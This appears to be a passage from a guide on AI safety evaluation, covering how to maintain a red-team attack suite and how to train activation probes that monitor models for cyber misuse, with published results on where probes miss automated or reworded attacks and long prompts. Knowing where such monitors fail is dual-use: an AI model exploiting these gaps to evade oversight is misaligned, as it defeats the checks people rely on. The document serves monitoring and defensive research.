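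Each change to that list should get a version number and an entry in a public or internal log, as Gray Swan does. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the team should run the old and new versions once on the same few models. If one of those models has an ASR of 4% on version 1 and 9% on version 2, the team knows the rise comes from a harder test rather than a decline in the model.

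Before scoring, the team should remove duplicates at a fixed similarity threshold and read a sample of the pairs just above and below it, because two requests can share most of their words and still test different rules. The duplicates can move to the regression list, where several wordings of one attack are useful.

The team should retire items from the safety measure when they no longer separate current models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped WildGuardTest, a public safety test, from another of its rankings, the Decision Index, in November because of saturation. The new version also raised the share of the index based on private data from 25% to 45%. Decisions to retire items must use the results of all the models together, because retiring only the items that one favoured model passes would reintroduce selection bias.

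New attacks should come from several sources, such as a contest, a retrained generator and real use, and should be developed on more than one model. If the team plans to rank two models, it should avoid attacks developed on only one of them. It should also store a random sample of the failed attempts with the successes. When the team adds new attacks, it should also update the harmless prompts that resemble them, or a model can improve its score by refusing anything that looks like the latest attacks.

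Finally, the team should hide part of the suite from everyone who trains the model. It can split each new batch at random and show developers only one half. Because the split is random, a much lower ASR on the open half is a sign that the developer has trained on it. With 300 attacks in each half, an ASR of 2% on the open half and 8% on the hidden half would be a difference of 6 percentage points, give or take about 3.5.

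Testing a commercial model on the sealed half through its public service sends those prompts to the company that makes the model, so the team needs the company to agree not to keep them or train on them. Without that agreement, the team should treat the prompts as seen after the first run and move them to the open half.

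## Using red-team data to study a model's internals and trace its faults

A team with access to a model's internals can use a labelled dataset not only to test the model but also to train a monitor that reads its internal activity and to help explain why a fault occurs.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the model uses to compute the next layer and eventually the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. Building a probe takes three steps.

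1. Run labelled conversations through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Fit a small classifier that predicts the labels from the activations, without changing the model.
3. Test the classifier on conversations that played no part in the fitting.

A simple probe uses the same formula as an encoder classifier, p = σ(w · h + b), but h is now an activation and training adjusts only w and b. An even simpler method sets w to the average activation of the harmful examples minus the average of the harmless ones. In both cases w is a direction in activation space, and examples whose activations lie further along it get higher scores.

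The third step matters because a good fit to the training examples means little. If each activation has 5,120 numbers, a linear probe can nearly always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, even when the labels are random.

Probes need little computing because the model has already produced the activations, but the team needs access to them. Casper and colleagues couldn't get GPT-3's activations through OpenAI's service, so they grouped its sentences with a separate text encoder. A probe also works on only one model, but a team can reuse the labelled conversations by running them through a new model and recording its activations.

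### Reflection AI's cyber misuse probe

Reflection AI, which develops the Beam model, did this on a large scale. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token Beam reads or writes. The team trained it on 52,387 conversations: 27,994 from deployment, 17,212 from an automated red team and 7,181 from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. Other models had produced some of these conversations, but the team ran all of them through Beam to get the activations.

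To label the data, a language model first divided each conversation into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then judged each passage using a fixed set of questions about the cyber policy and the conversation up to that point. When an answer was uncertain, it worked through more specific questions or followed both branches. A passage got a label only if every remaining branch led to the same verdict. Unlabelled passages stayed in the conversation as context but didn't count in training. This produced 1,041,072 labelled training passages, 22% of them harmful.

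In the test data, fewer than 0.1% of requests and model responses had no label. That is surprisingly few given how hard it is to tell attack from defence in this subject, so the rule for doubtful cases probably catches few of the labelling model's mistakes.

The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers. It reduces each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages too. The training loss for a passage is

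loss = Σₜ αₜ ℓ(sₜ, y), with αₜ = exp(sₜ ÷ η) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ ÷ η),

where y is the passage's label, sₜ is the score at token t before conversion to a probability, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. The weights α favour the highest-scoring tokens. With η at 0.1, a token that scores 0.5 more than another counts about 150 times as much. Training therefore mainly raises the highest score in each harmful passage and lowers the highest score in each harmless one. This suits a monitor that raises an alarm when any token passes the threshold.

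Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with text classifiers, including Kimi K3, a general model that received the policy in its instructions along with each passage and its context. They set every threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set.

| Share flagged in the test data | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages | 10.8% | 7.2% |
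| Conversations containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Conversations without harm | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe and Kimi K3 were almost equally good at deciding whether a conversation contained harm, but the probe was better at finding where the harm was. Part of that advantage came from flagging more passages of every kind, although the probe also did better at equal false positive rates. The probe was also trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, so it may have learned some of that process's tendencies, which Kimi K3 had no opportunity to learn.

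Most of the probe's false flags came from conversations that contained harm. It flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in those conversations, but only 0.8% of passages in conversations without harm. When the team read some of the flagged passages, many looked harmful, so the probe's flags had revealed errors in the test labels.

This result depended on labelling individual passages. When the team trained the same kind of probe with one label per conversation, its score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.90 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it became slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm somewhere.

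The team also replayed attacks by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had made 15,507 attempts at 88 goals and succeeded 1,282 times, an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.27% per attempt. The probe flagged 1,171 of the successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during it, leaving 87 unflagged, or 0.56% of attempts. Shade had originally achieved 77 of the 88 goals, and for 16 of them there was at least one success that the probe didn't flag. Shade had never received feedback from the probe, so these attacks were static, and an adaptive attacker would probably get past the probe more often.

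Text classifiers did better than the probe on two outside tests. On single requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, the probe flagged 78.7% of the harmful requests and 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 flagged 75.5% and 2.9%. At low false positive rates, all three text classifiers in the study beat the probe on this benchmark. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe raised false alarms in 18 and Kimi K3 in one, although the probe scored every token while the text classifiers judged whole sessions.

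Red-team data alone would not have been enough. A probe trained only on conversations from the automated red team scored 0.70 on deployment and vendor data, on the same scale as before. A probe trained on about as many passages from a mixture of all the sources scored 0.84.

### Google's probes on unfamiliar inputs

Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data, as Google found. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests hidden among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. They also tested the probes on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise the request.

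| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
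| Probe using the highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If 50 tokens each score 10 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they raise the average by less than 0.001. Taking the highest single scores avoids this but can cause false alarms, because any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless prompt may score high by mistake. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that averages scores over short stretches of the prompt and takes the highest average. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

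Neither remedy helped much with the rewritten attacks. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when given the text. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Google's figures can't be compared directly with Reflection AI's, because the attacks, models and thresholds were different and Google's probes read only the user's input. Both studies suggest testing a probe separately on each conversation length and each source of attacks it will be used on.

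### CommonClaim and the search for truth inside models

Researchers also use probes to study what a model represents, and some have reused CommonClaim, the dataset from the GPT-3 experiment, to do so. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They trained probes on simple sentences, such as statements that a city is in a certain country, and used CommonClaim as one of the harder tests. Because the dataset stores both contractors' votes, they could keep only the statements on which the two agreed.

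A probe trained on such simple sentences may learn something other than truth. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so the probe might measure how closely two words are associated, or how likely the text is. Negated sentences help distinguish truth from word association, because "Paris is not in France" is false although its words are closely associated. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on sentences and their opposites worked better on new datasets. They also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where the true sentences tended to be the unlikely ones, so likelihood can't fully explain the truth probes' results.

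The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences without "not". In some early layers, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind but ranked nearly all the negated ones the wrong way round. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

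CommonClaim's varied sentences make the difference between true and false statements harder to see in a model's activations. When Long and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions, true and false statements about cities formed separate groups, but those from CommonClaim stayed mixed. A probe may still find a direction that separates them, because the plot shows only the two directions with the most variation, which in varied text may have little to do with truth. The team's probes predicted whichever answer the model had been instructed to give, even a false one, so a high score didn't establish that a probe detected truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends separating the answer's symbol from its meaning. For example, a researcher could have "A" stand for true in half the prompts and for false in the rest.

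Because CommonClaim's labels record common belief, a probe that detected what most people believe would do as well on it as one that detected truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate the two either. A few hundred common misconceptions would be a better test than thousands of ordinary facts, because a claim such as "camels store water in their humps" should score low on a truth probe and high on a probe for common belief.

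*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) comes close to such a test with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Models were wrong on 39% of the TruthfulQA items they were most confident about. For every model tested, probes separated true from false on those items better than the model's own confidence did. This suggests that the activations contain information about truth that the answers don't show.

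It is less clear whether there is one direction for truth in general. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task mostly failed on others and that their directions were nearly orthogonal, but it counted any cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.4 would be a strong resemblance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe, but it counted any result better than chance as a success.

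Later users can also misunderstand a dataset. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) used CommonClaim to test whether changes in a prompt's wording mislead a probe. The paper described the dataset as containing many questions designed to trick a model, but CommonClaim contains none.

### When a harm probe tracks wording

Harm probes can learn shortcuts too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on new prompts from the same datasets. But a probe on Llama 3.1 70B that scored 99.4% on such prompts recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. A classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, so those datasets could be sorted without understanding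 harm.

Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless and kept the grammar, to find out what the probes were detecting. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still classified 79% of the altered AdvBench requests as malicious. The share fell to 4% after GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests, which shows that the probe had been reacting mainly to the form of the sentence. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words.

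Much of the problem probably comes from the training data. The harmless prompts came from general collections of instructions, so they differed from the harmful ones in style as well as content. Google's training data included harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and its chosen probe flagged 6.7% of such questions in the test. Although the tests differ, this result suggests that better training examples can remove some of the shortcuts.

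### Controls

| Control | What the team does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Matched harmless examples | Pairs each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words | The two get similar scores |
| Held-out topics | Keeps a whole subject or source out of training | Accuracy drops sharply on it |
| Text-only baseline | Trains a word-counting classifier on the same records | It does as well as the probe |
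| Shuffled labels | Assigns labels at random, then trains and tests again | Accuracy on new examples is above chance |
| Changed activations | Moves activations along the probe's direction while the model runs | The model behaves as before |

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the text-only baseline into a measure. The floor is how well simple inputs predict the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. The probe's contribution is

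(probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

With a ceiling of 0.9, a probe that scores 0.6 recovers 63% of the available range if the floor is 0.1, but only 14% if the floor is 0.55. Garg applied a floor based on the text alone to four well-known probing studies. Some of their claims held up, but the results behind others came largely from the text itself.

A team can test its evaluation by shuffling the labels. If a probe predicts random labels better than chance on supposedly new examples, it must be recognising something from training. To catch near-copies, the team should give all the attacks in a related group the same random label, because shuffling records separately would give near-copies different labels and hide the problem.

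These controls show whether a probe detects the right property, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then asked the model whether each statement was true, and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones.

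On Llama 2 13B, a direction based on the difference between averages scored 0.77, while one fitted by logistic regression on the same city sentences scored only 0.13. The two probes classified the test statements about equally well, so their accuracy alone didn't show which direction affected the answers. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although its probe was poor at recognising truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because the true test statements were also the likely ones. An intervention therefore needs its own controls, such as a random direction of the same size and a direction for each rival explanation.

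Explaining a fault requires the intervention, which tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A team that only wants a monitor can skip it, because the probe can give a useful warning even if the model doesn't use that information.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

Rival explanations are also a concern when a team traces a fault. Suppose the pharmacy has 120 confirmed failures in which its chatbot stated a dose. The team groups them by how similar their questions and answers are, then reads each group. In the largest group, with 45 failures, customers ask how long a pack will last, and the chatbot shows its calculation from the daily dose.

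The team can think of several causes. The chatbot may be weak on certain medicines, the number in the question may prompt it to calculate, or it may treat a question as a request for a dose only if the customer asks for one directly. To choose between them, the team changes one part of the question at a time and samples 50 answers to each version.

| Version of the question | Answers stating a dose |
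|---|---|
| How long will this pack of 28 last? | 22 of 50 |
| Same question, different medicine | 21 of 50 |
| Same question, no pack size | 20 of 50 |
| Is this pack of 28 in stock? | 0 of 50 |
| How many should I take a day? | 1 of 50 |

Changing the medicine or removing the number makes almost no difference. The chatbot refuses the direct question but fails when the dose is a step towards another answer, which supports the third explanation.

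If the team can read the chatbot's activations, a probe trained to recognise requests for a dose can narrow this down. A high score on the direct question and a low one on the pack question would suggest that the chatbot doesn't recognise the indirect request. High scores on both would suggest that it recognises the request and answers anyway.

Marks and Tegmark used another method that suits pairs of nearly identical prompts. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the name of a city, copied activations from one run into the other, one position and layer at a time, and recorded which copies changed the answer. The pharmacy's team could do the same with the pack question and the direct one to find where the chatbot processes them differently, although it is harder to match positions between prompts that differ in several words.

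Next, the team searches the training data for conversations about how long medicines last. It finds 300 from an old telephone service in which staff routinely stated the daily dose. These are a plausible cause of the failures but not a proven one, so the team trains one copy of the chatbot without them and another without 300 other conversations chosen at random. If the failures disappear only from the first copy, the old conversations were probably responsible. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually can't do this because they have no access to the training data, so they have to base their explanation on the prompts.

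Finally, the team tests the repaired chatbot on new questions from people who haven't seen the original failures. If none of 300 answers states a dose, the true failure rate on such questions is probably below 1%. Some of the new questions should need the dose for a different purpose, such as working out how many packs to take on a three-week trip. If the chatbot still fails on those, the repair has corrected its response to one question without removing the cause. The team should also check that customers who ask when to reorder still get a useful reply, such as an offer to have a pharmacist call them.
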